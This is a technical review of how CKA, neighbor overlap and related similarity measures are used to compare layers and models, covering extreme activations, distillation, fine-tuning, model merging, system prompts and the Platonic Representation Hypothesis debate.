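Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python looks like a hub under the cosine and an outlier under CKA. The coefficients describe how proximity varies with length, not how high proximity is, so they don't quite show this. The explanation also seems to reverse the effect of length. Python solutions were the shortest, and the formula gives a shorter text lower cosines with all other texts, so length should make Python look less central. A positive coefficient fits this, because Python's disadvantage shrinks as the lengths become more equal. The main finding, that differences in length can account for most of the variation in an averaged cosine, still holds.

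The evidence that CKA solves the problem is weaker for ordinary text. In Mistral-7B, length ratio explained 23 percent of the variation in cosine for English and French sentence pairs and 33 percent for English and German. It explained less than 1 percent of the variation in CKA, but the CKA scores averaged 0.9997 with a standard deviation of at most 0.001, so there was almost no variation to explain. Mitra and Kumar computed CKA separately for each sentence pair, using only the tokens that appeared in both sentences, and required at least three shared tokens. With three inputs, the chance baseline can be as high as 1, so the near-perfect scores are poor evidence that Mistral represents the languages similarly.

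Centering may explain much of the advantage that Mitra and Kumar attribute to CKA. Subtracting the mean activation over many texts before taking the cosine would remove μ, and unrelated texts would then have a cosine near 0 at any length. Text length still affects CKA on averaged activations, but less strongly. If tokens vary independently, the average of 400 tokens lies only half as far from the mean as the average of 100, so short texts have more influence on the CKA score. Mitra and Kumar also state that CKA is invariant to every invertible linear map, which is true of CCA but not of CKA.

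### Extreme activations

Real models have activations more extreme than the 10 on the first token in the example above. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few activations that are far larger than the rest and always occur in the same places. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two dimensions of the activation vector, on the first token and on the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they also appear in two dimensions, but only on the first token.

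Such activations can dominate any average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random ones, so it had to exclude the first token. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had already found that earlier cosine-based analyses of language models were extremely sensitive to a few "rogue" dimensions.

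When the inputs are individual tokens, a few extreme tokens can dominate the variance even after centering, as the dominant images did in large vision networks. Two models can then have a CKA score near 1 just because the same tokens are extreme in both.

Real models come close to this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whose largest activations reach only 30 to 40, require hundreds of components.

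*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes these massive activations from outlier dimensions, which have extreme values on most inputs and help a model predict frequent words. Centering removes the constant part of an outlier dimension, so only its variation across tokens affects CKA.

In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of how extreme activations affect a CKA heatmap. They studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Before any training, they computed linear CKA between every layer of the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and every layer of the teacher, Qwen3-4B, using tokens sampled from 200 texts of up to 512 tokens each. CKA averaged 0.98 across a large block of middle layers, and some pairs reached 0.99. Yet the student solved 24.5 percent of the problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test, while the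 teacher solved 82.9 percent.

Yang and colleagues then removed the 1 percent of dimensions with the largest activations, 20 of 2,048 in the student and 25 of 2,560 in the teacher. Before the removal, the best matches for the student's layers were concentrated in a few teacher layers. Afterward, they moved closer to the diagonal, which pairs layers at the same relative depth. Teacher layers 16 to 26 were still not the best match for any student layer, and the two models' last layers had a CKA of only 0.38.

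The paper also checks what the layers do by translating each layer's activations into a predicted token. In the student, agreement between this token and the model's final token rose gradually from layer 12. In the teacher, agreement stayed near zero until 63 percent of the way through the network. Middle layers with a CKA of 0.98 can therefore be at very different stages of producing an answer.

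Training experiments also failed to support CKA as a guide to which layers correspond. When Yang and colleagues trained the student to imitate the teacher's activations at the same relative depth, its score rose from 25 to 46 percent in ten steps and then fell to 11 percent. The score rose and fell in the same way when they instead paired each student layer with the teacher layer that matched it best by CKA. Leaving the extreme dimensions out of the imitation lowered the final score to 5.6 percent, so these dimensions aren't necessarily useless to the model, even though they obscure comparisons.

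Removing dimensions works only if the extreme values are concentrated in individual neurons. A rotation would spread them over many neurons without changing CKA. Removing the first principal component or the extreme tokens avoids this limitation.

### Between layers

Comparisons within one model usually look for groups of similar layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses CKA to choose layers for speculative decoding, a method that speeds up a model by letting a smaller one draft its next tokens. Let M be the CKA heatmap of all layers. The transition score between layer ℓ and the next is the distance between their rows:

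δ = ‖M(ℓ+1, ·) − M(ℓ, ·)‖

A large score marks a boundary between groups of layers. Suppose four layers form two pairs, with a CKA of 0.9 between layers in the same pair and 0.2 between layers in different pairs. The score is then 0.14 between layers 1 and 2 but 1.50 between layers 2 and 3.

In a language model's CKA heatmap, a boundary between groups of layers may simply mark the layer where extreme activations appear or disappear. Recomputing the heatmap without those activations would show whether the boundary remains. Even if it does, CKA alone would show only that the geometry changes there. Skipping or swapping layers, as Jacobs and colleagues did with vision Transformers, is a better test of whether the layers within a group do the same job.

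### Fine-tuning and forgetting

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) credits Phang and colleagues (2021) with the early finding that fine-tuning BERT-type models mainly changes their later layers. Newer models show the same pattern, including the four fine-tuned models mentioned at the start of this report.

The kind of training also affects how much a representation changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for its own correct answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct both ways on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of the model's performance on six unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting.

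Shenfeld and colleagues then compared the original and trained models on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. These are CKNNA scores, which count only pairs of inputs that are close neighbors in both models, although the graph's caption refers to CKA. Ordinary CKA could be much higher than 0.56 if supervised fine-tuning changed which paragraphs were close neighbors but kept the broad layout of the representations.

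On the benchmarks, the model whose representations changed more also forgot more. In a small image-classification experiment, however, the KL divergence between the original and trained models' output probabilities on the new task predicted forgetting better than the distance that hidden activations moved. The divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the distance explained 52 to 55 percent. Supervised training also caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose its labels to minimize that divergence. The values 0.94 and 0.56 therefore describe two training runs rather than fixed properties of the two methods.

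### Merging translation models

Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, without further training. Gain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct separately on eight translation tasks, one in each direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each task had 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. They measured ordinary linear CKA between the fine-tuned models, averaging separately over the tokens of the source sentence and those of its translation.

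The table gives each model's average CKA with the other three models for the same direction at layer 36, the last layer. It also gives BLEU, a standard translation score, for each separate model and a model merged from all four. The merged scores are from SCE-Merging, the method with the best average in both directions.

| Direction | CKA, source | CKA, translation | BLEU, separate | BLEU, merged |
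|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.25 | 29.2 | 9.9 |
| English to Bengali | 0.96 | 0.25 | 15.5 | 3.3 |
| English to Tamil | 0.97 | 0.12 | 12.6 | 0.7 |
| English to Telugu | 0.97 | 0.10 | 15.6 | 0.5 |
| Hindi to English | 0.62 | 0.89 | 37.8 | 33.5 |
| Bengali to English | 0.60 | 0.88 | 33.0 | 27.0 |
| Tamil to English | 0.43 | 0.78 | 28.0 | 10.0 |
| Telugu to English | 0.48 | 0.83 | 31.8 | 18.1 |

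Models that translate from English represent the English source very similarly but the translation very differently, and merging them destroys most of their translation ability. Models that translate into English show the reverse pattern and lose less ability when merged. Across the eight translation directions, the rank correlation between CKA on the translation side and the share of BLEU retained after merging is 0.98.

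The drop is sudden. One layer earlier, the four models that start from English still had translation-side scores between 0.69 and 0.89. The drop also appears when each fine-tuned model is compared with the original on the same text, with scores of 0.15 to 0.29 at layer 36. Since Qwen models have extreme activations, the high scores just before the last layer could hide earlier differences.

Gain and colleagues conclude that merging fails because the models' final layers produce incompatible geometries. The most direct evidence is their finding that putting language-specific upper layers back into the merged model improved its translations. The correlation is weaker evidence because the original model was also much worse at translating into the four Indian languages than into English, which could affect both CKA and merging. To check, they repeated the merging with German, French, Arabic and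 Ukrainian, which the original model handled better. The best merged model then averaged 20.9 BLEU, slightly above the original's 19.4, but still lost most of the gain from fine-tuning. A weak starting point therefore made the failure worse but was not its only cause.

### System prompts

The same model can also represent the same text differently under different instructions. In "The System Prompt Illusion", Usama and Chang gave 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters 100 questions, each with no system prompt and with 20 different ones. A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. For each question and layer, they computed ordinary linear CKA between the activations with and without the prompt, with tokens as inputs, and averaged over the questions. They counted a layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. For comparison, splitting the data for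 one and the same prompt in half gave an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. (The paper puts the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but these figures give about 16.)

| Type of prompt | Share of layers changed, % |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3 |
| Output format | 44.5 |
| Subject area | 26.2 |
| Safety rules | 7.3 |
| Minimal instructions | 4.9 |

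These are averages over the 14 smaller models. Prompt length doesn't explain the order, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the personas. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and that this helps explain why users can so often get around the instructions.

CKA can't support that conclusion alone, because centering removes any vector that a prompt adds equally to every token's activations. A safety prompt could shift all tokens by the same large amount toward refusal, the concept direction described in the previous section, and CKA would still be 1. In the same paper, a linear classifier identified the type of prompt from the difference between a model's activations with and without it. Its average accuracy was 97.8 percent, compared with 21 percent for guessing. Usama and Chang conclude that the information is present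 but has little effect, but a large uniform shift that CKA can't detect could equally explain the result.

They also found that a prompt removing all restrictions changed the same layers as the safety prompts, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two CKA profiles. They infer that both kinds of prompt use the same computational pathways. But each profile compares a prompt with no prompt, not the two prompts with each other. The paper proves that, for small changes, CKA falls with the square of the size of the change, so a change and its opposite would give nearly the same profile.

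To test whether the changed layers affect the output, Usama and Chang replaced activations with those from the run without a prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, doing this at the five layers with the lowest CKA altered the output more than doing it at the five with the highest. The experiment used ten coding questions and measured how much of the answer looked like code, so it doesn't test the claim about safety. Across models, the share of changed layers had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how much the answers varied between prompts.

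The differences between models are harder to interpret. The share of changed layers ranged from 3.6 percent in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8 percent in OLMo-2-7B. These two models were also at opposite extremes of activation size in "Model Internal Sleuthing", with activations of around 8,000 in Qwen and none above about 40 in OLMo. If the inputs included tokens with extreme activations, those tokens could have kept Qwen's CKA near 1 however the prompt affected the others.

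### The same rule in different words

CKA can also compare one model's activations on two matched sets of texts. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of four-word sequences that follow the same pattern but share no words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" (both ABBA). They computed CKA between the two sets' activations at the final word, mainly in Qwen3 models, and found that it rose in the middle layers.

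This test is meant to detect agreement on categories, which can inflate CKA between image classifiers. The words within each pattern are unrelated across the two sets, so a high score must come from something the paired sequences have in common, though not necessarily the whole pattern. For example, the last two words are the same in AABB and ABAA but different in ABBA and ABAB, and a model that represented only this distinction would still have a CKA above chance.

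Zhang and colleagues also ran a more specific test, training a classifier to identify the pattern from sequences in one vocabulary and testing it on sequences in the other. Its accuracy rose at a similar depth to CKA, while the words themselves became harder to identify. They used a separate measure to find the attention heads that did most to combine information. In Gemma3-12B, removing these heads lowered reasoning accuracy more than removing random heads. In Qwen3-8B, such heads were most common in the middle layers. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that middle layers represent abstract patterns, but most of the support comes from the probes and from removing heads rather than from CKA.

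### Between model families

The simplest comparison of separate models is between copies of one architecture trained from different random initializations. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) does this for small models trained on artificial grammars, using the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers at every token. It notes that a high CKA means the copies organize the tokens similarly but doesn't identify which features they share.

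Models from different families can be far less alike. One informal experiment used debiased CKA to compare small Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, at nine depths each on 10,000 text samples. The best layer pair from two different families scored about 0.2, though no random re-pairing reached that level. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which share a tokenizer, scored 0.91 for their best layer pair and averaged 0.61 over all pairs. When linear maps were used to transfer a topic classifier between models, a classifier trained on one Llama model worked almost as well on the other, but transfer between Gemma and Qwen was weak and inconsistent.

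"Convergence Without Understanding" reports much higher scores between families. Usama and Chang compared 14 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They used ordinary linear CKA at the last token of the prompt and averaged over all 91 pairs of models. They challenge Huh and colleagues' idea that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. They argue that if this idea is right, models should be most alike on the questions they answer correctly.

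They found the opposite, with CKA averaging 0.897 on the 201 questions that at most four models got right and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten got right. Two models with about 70 billion parameters showed a similar difference. Usama and Chang suggest that hard questions make attention more diffuse, which leaves less room for models to differ. Attention was more diffuse on harder questions in six models, but this is only a correlation.

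The difference in CKA between hard and easy questions varies by subject. CKA was higher on hard questions by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 in common sense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when the questions are pooled, so much of the pooled difference may reflect which subjects the hard and easy questions came from. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.912 for the five questions that every model answered correctly, but with only five inputs, ordinary CKA can be that high for unrelated models.

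Usama and Chang also divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but arrive at answers differently. However, another of their analyses gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on how one groups the layers.

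Their third argument uses an intervention. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations was 66 percent accurate on another model, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5 percent of answers, or 5.5 percent in a larger test. The paper concludes that models share information about correctness without using it, but removing such a weak signal would probably change few answers even if the models do use information about correctness.

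The strongest evidence is that randomly initialized versions of the 14 models had a higher average CKA than the trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612). Neighbor overlap, which doesn't depend on a few large components, was also higher for the untrained models (0.592 versus 0.435). A CKA of 0.8 between two language models is therefore not evidence that they learned the same thing in training.

The trained models' CKA was 0.000 at the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before any processing. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different tokenizers. A simpler explanation may be that chat models' prompts usually end with the same few formatting tokens. If the last token is the same in every prompt, its embedding is too, and centering turns every embedding into a zero vector, with no variation left to compare.

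Similarity can also persist between architectures that process text differently. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compares two-layer Transformers with LSTMs and GRUs, two recurrent networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update a running memory. The study trained them on five artificial tasks, including modular arithmetic and nested brackets, and averaged CKA heatmaps over eight random starts. On the bracket task, the two recurrent networks scored 0.90 with each other on a normalized similarity index, but only 0.55 to 0.68 with the Transformer.

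The recurrent networks also performed much better than the Transformer under the same training procedure, so some of that gap may reflect performance rather than architecture. Yet CKA between architectures remained moderate even on tasks where all the networks performed near chance. Since none of the networks had learned to solve those tasks, the similarity must have come from the data or from simple heuristics they had all learned.

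## Comparing vision models with language models

CKA compares two networks on the same inputs, but vision models can't take text as input, and most language models can't take photos. Researchers therefore use captioned photos, giving the photos to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and treat each photo and its caption as one input.

### Pairing photos with captions

Let xᵢ be the i-th photo and yᵢ its caption. With f as the function that turns an input into an activation vector, the two Gram matrices are

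K_image(i, j) = f_image(xᵢ) · f_image(xⱼ)

K_text(i, j) = f_text(yᵢ) · f_text(yⱼ)

Both tables have n rows and n columns, so CKA and neighbor overlap work as before. Suppose the vision model places a photo of a lighthouse closest to a photo of a harbor. Neighbor overlap is then higher if the language model also places the lighthouse's caption closest to the harbor's caption.

The score therefore depends on the captions as well as the models. If the captions named the photographers instead of describing the scenes, the score would be low even for two excellent models.

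Most studies follow the protocol of Huh and colleagues, who used 1,024 pairs from WIT, a collection of Wikipedia images with their captions. The protocol represents each photo by the class token's activations and each caption by the average of its tokens' activations. It then clips the most extreme values, rescales each vector to length 1, scores every pair of layers and reports the highest score.

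### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photos and captions are the shadows, and the world they both come from is the real objects.

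"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which leaves less room for idiosyncratic ones.

The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is neighbor overlap, which measures how much two models agree about which inputs are neighbors. Language models that predicted web text better agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. Vision models from the CLIP family, which learn by matching images with captions, had the highest overlap with language models, but it fell after they were trained further to classify ImageNet photos. The study also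 compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those able to solve more tasks were more alike.

With CKA, the trend was very weak even between models of the same modality. Neighbor overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, against about 0.01 by chance, so even the best-matched pair shared an average of just 1.6 of an input's ten neighbors. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

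The debate since then concerns whether vision and language models have more similar representations than chance would predict, whether that similarity grows as the models become more capable, and whether they are approaching one shared model of reality. These claims need separate evidence. Similarity scores could rise for years and still level off far below 1, so even a clear upward trend wouldn't establish the third claim.

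### More agreement than chance

Vision and language models almost certainly agree more than they would by chance. Gröger and colleagues paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, for 204 pairs, and calibrated the scores by re-pairing the inputs at random. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 500 re-pairings for each pair of models and found that neighbor overlap was significantly above chance for all 204 pairs.

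Judging how large the agreement is requires a better reference than chance, such as the agreement between two models of the same modality. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) compared several kinds of model pairs on two datasets with human-written captions, COCO (short captions) and DOCCI (long, detailed ones). The vision models DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without text, had an overlap above 0.3 with language models adapted to produce one vector per text. Two models of the same modality had an overlap of about 0.5.

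The image and text encoders of CLIP and of SigLIP 2, a similar model, scored lower than these separately trained pairs, even though they were trained to match images with text. This surprising result may partly reflect the quality of the text models, since CLIP's text encoder is far smaller than the language models in the other pairs. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model trained on images and text together, scored highest of the vision-language combinations.

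The agreement is concentrated in certain layers. On WIT, overlap between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B peaked at 0.143, between DINOv3's layer 21 and Qwen3-8B's layer 30. Herbst and colleagues found most of the agreement in later layers, but the final layers never scored highest and sometimes scored far lower. Comparing only final layers would therefore underestimate the agreement.

The agreement between vision and language models also takes up few dimensions. Keeping only the principal components that explain 40 percent of each layer's variance left the overlap unchanged or slightly higher for most models. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models' layers have between 1,536 and 5,120. The agreement disappeared when only a handful of components were kept.

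Preprocessing also affects measured agreement. CKA centers the Gram matrices, but neighbor overlap usually compares uncentered activation vectors. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) took 30 representations from text, image and image-text models, subtracted each one's mean vector and rescaled the results to length 1. Neighbor overlap on COCO increased for every pair. Some of the gap between models in earlier studies was therefore probably due to differences in their mean vectors.

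### Does agreement grow with capability?

Larger models tend to have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise an uncorrected CKA score by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore measured how closely each score tracked the language models' capability before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
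| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. If two models arranged all inputs identically, they would also agree on neighbors, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one.

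However, the correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the calibration may have removed part of the trend. Shi and colleagues found that the calibration threshold follows the layer pair with the largest chance baseline, and that baseline may grow faster with model size than the best score does.

Suppose a researcher compares a small and a large language model with the same vision model:

| | Small model | Large model |
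|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA of any layer pair | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Largest chance baseline of any layer pair | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Calibrated score | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.22 for the small model and (0.36 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.18 for the large one, so it falls with size even though CKA rises. If the best-scoring layer pair has a chance baseline of only 0.05 in both cases, correcting that pair by its own baseline gives 0.26 for the small model and 0.33 for the large one, which is a rise with size. In that case, the fall in the calibrated score came from a different pair of layers, whose variance is spread over many components.

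Neighbor overlap does not have this problem because its chance baseline is k/(n − 1) for every pair of layers, regardless of their width. The same calibration can therefore affect CKA and neighbor overlap very differently.

Shi and colleagues tested the explanation on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA, averaged over vision models:

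| Family | Parameters | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where each doubling in model size raised CKA by 0.024 and the threshold by 0.006. In the other three families, the largest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. The team could also forecast the thresholds from each model's own activations. These forecasts were precise enough to predict which calibrated score would be higher in 352 of 357 comparisons involving Pythia models, and all 352 predictions were correct.

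One result doesn't fit the example above. Shi and colleagues expected the upward trend on LLaMA-1 to survive when they corrected each layer pair by its own baseline before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88. So an unrelated pair of layers can't be the only cause of that reversal. When they instead fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration didn't change the direction of the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right because the answer depends on which layers one compares.

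Even the trend in neighbor overlap depends on whether extreme activations are clipped, a step that few papers discuss. Under the standard protocol, which clips them, the trend with size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models was 0.84 for neighbor overlap and 0.70 for CKA, both corrected for chance. When Shi and colleagues only rescaled the vectors to length 1, without clipping, the trends became −0.92 and −1.00. Language models often have a few enormous activations, and leaving them in can apparently make agreement fall with model size.

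**Newer language models.** A trend among models from 2023 and 2024 may not hold for later ones. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared 55 language models, from BLOOMZ to recent releases, with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line to the older models and used R² to measure how well it predicted the newer models' overlap. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the newer models' average every time, and negative for worse ones.

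On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line's R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. The newer models were more capable, but their overlap with DINOv2 had leveled off. Leaving out models with additional training to follow instructions or reason didn't change this. The line still had some predictive value with the two older measures, a commonsense test and the prediction of Wikipedia text, where R² was 0.30 and 0.49.

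Herbst and colleagues attribute the weak trend mainly to WIT's short, noisy captions. They correlated 21 language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with their overlap with DINOv3:

| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |
| WIT, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |

The correlation barely falls when captions describe the same photos in far fewer words, so caption length alone can't explain the difference between datasets. With 21 models, though, the gap between 0.66 and 0.46 could be chance.

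The two studies also tested different things. A correlation across old and new models can be high even if the newest have stopped improving, as long as the oldest are clearly worse. Challenging the finding that agreement has leveled off would require repeating the test by Koepke and colleagues with DOCCI's captions.

The correlation between overlap and capability also depends on the benchmark. On DOCCI, overlap correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on science questions but had no significant correlation with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that overlap tracks knowledge about the world, which photos also contain, rather than mathematical skill.

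The results for other media are mixed. Gröger and colleagues found that the overlap between language models and the larger video models they tested increased with language-model capability, but calibrated CKA did not. Koepke and colleagues found only a slight increase for video and none for sound, possibly because the sound captions were terse.

### How fine the agreement is

An input's ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 are the closest 1 percent of the dataset, but they may not be very close to the input. If the dataset contains only two photos of cars, any reasonable vision model will place them near each other, and any reasonable language model will do the same with their captions.

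Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 photos but searched for their neighbors in collections of up to 15 million. In a larger collection, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. For DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters, overlap fell sharply:

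| Neighbors counted | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When they instead counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbors, overlap stayed roughly constant. On a million pairs, the link with capability disappeared with ten neighbors but returned with 10,000, or 1 percent.

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give among 15 million pairs. Koepke and colleagues don't dispute this, but they argue that identical representations would agree at every distance, so an overlap below 1 percent means the representations have not converged, however far above chance it is.

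As a control, the study ran the same test on pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, to check whether any two models would disagree about such fine distinctions. These pairs kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so models of the same modality do agree on close neighbors, whereas vision and language models largely don't.

Shi and colleagues confirmed the pattern on COCO, with between 256 and 16,384 photos. With ten neighbors, median overlap for vision-language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. For each type of pair they estimated a slope, where −1 means that doubling the collection halves the overlap, as it would by chance, and 0 means that the size has no effect:

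| Type of pair | Slope |
|---|---|
| Vision and language | −0.57 |
| Two vision models | −0.21 |
| Two copies of one language model, different random starts | −0.01 |

They attribute the collapse at least partly to a change of scale, since an input's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection and the comparison therefore tests finer distances. When the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the collection, scores were comparable, with results for 10 and 100 neighbors within 4 percent of each other.

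The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Koepke and colleagues also describe the fixed number of neighbors as a test that becomes finer as the collection grows. Both sets of results support the conclusion that vision and language models agree about broad similarities and much less about fine ones. They also weaken the case for the word "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis, because Gröger and colleagues measured agreement on the nearest 1 percent of a small collection, which is closer to agreement on categories than on fine similarities.

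One photo can also have many valid captions, and one caption can fit many photos. To see how this affects the score, Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each photo and another with 12 generated images for each text. Overlap fell as they added alternatives on one side, even though they counted any caption or image from the right source as a match. The drop comes mostly from a flaw in the measure. When each text has several images, an image's nearest neighbors may be other images made from the same text, while the text's nearest neighbors must be different texts.

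### Where CKA and rank correlation part ways

CKA can be high even when representations agree only coarsely, because it gives most weight to the largest principal components. Koepke and colleagues measured this on ImageNet photos with detailed machine-written captions. They expressed the similarity between DINOv2 and 12 language models as a share of the similarity between good vision models. This share was 83 to 92 percent with CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent with representational similarity analysis using rank correlation.

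They then kept only the largest components in each model and added the others step by step. The rank correlation between vision and language peaked at 0.75 with three components, which carry 80 percent of CKA's weight, and fell to 0.55 with all components. Two vision models showed no such drop. Adding the smaller components brought each model steadily closer to its own full representation, so they are not just noise.

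These results fit the idea that the two modalities share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. The comparison within classes fits this idea less well. Among photos of the same ImageNet class, the rank correlation between vision and language was 77 to 85 percent of the figure for vision models, compared with 51 to 58 percent for all photos together. If disagreement grew steadily with detail, the share should be lower within classes.

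Longer captions raised agreement between vision and language models, but only up to a point. Huh and colleagues had already found that more detailed captions raise neighbor overlap, and shortening the DOCCI captions lowered it. On ImageNet, however, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues take this as evidence that the remaining gap comes from how the models organize information rather than from missing information. That is plausible but not certain, because the later sentences of a long caption may still omit the visual details that make two photos of the same breed of dog look alike.

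### Shared spanning trees

Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a contrast between their results could come from either difference or both. You et al. wanted a measure that is global but ignores exact distances, and chose the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

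After calibration, this score was above chance for all 204 pairs and grew with model capability, much like neighbor overlap. The paper concludes that convergence isn't limited to neighborhoods.

To test whether distances agree too, they gave each shared link a weight,

w = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1, but nearly zero for τ = 0.01. They applied the same weights to shared neighbors:

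| τ | Neighbor overlap retained, % | Tree overlap retained, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Some drop is inevitable because a smaller τ lowers the weight of every link that isn't exactly equal in length. The increase with capability also flattened as the tolerance got stricter, which is more informative. As models become more capable, they become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but the distances between those inputs converge much less.

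The trees are less global than they seem, because many of their links join nearest neighbors. For four inputs at positions 0, 1, 3 and 3.5 on a line, the tree has three links. Two of them, from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 3.5, join nearest neighbors, and only the link from 1 to 3 connects separate groups. Shi and colleagues prove that a tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, provided that no two distances are equal. If that link were missing, adding it and removing a longer link from the same input would give a shorter tree.

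In real pairs of vision and language models, about 88 percent of the shared links were of this kind, which explains the rank correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbor overlap in the study by You and colleagues. The remaining links agree more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with model size. Spanning trees therefore add some evidence of global agreement but little of global convergence.

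### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues place these measures in an order. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. From strongest to weakest, two models could have:

1. the same distances between all inputs
2. the same distances up to a common scale, which is what a linear CKA of 1 requires
3. the same order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the farthest
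4. the same ranking of the other inputs by distance from each input
5. the same k nearest neighbors for each input

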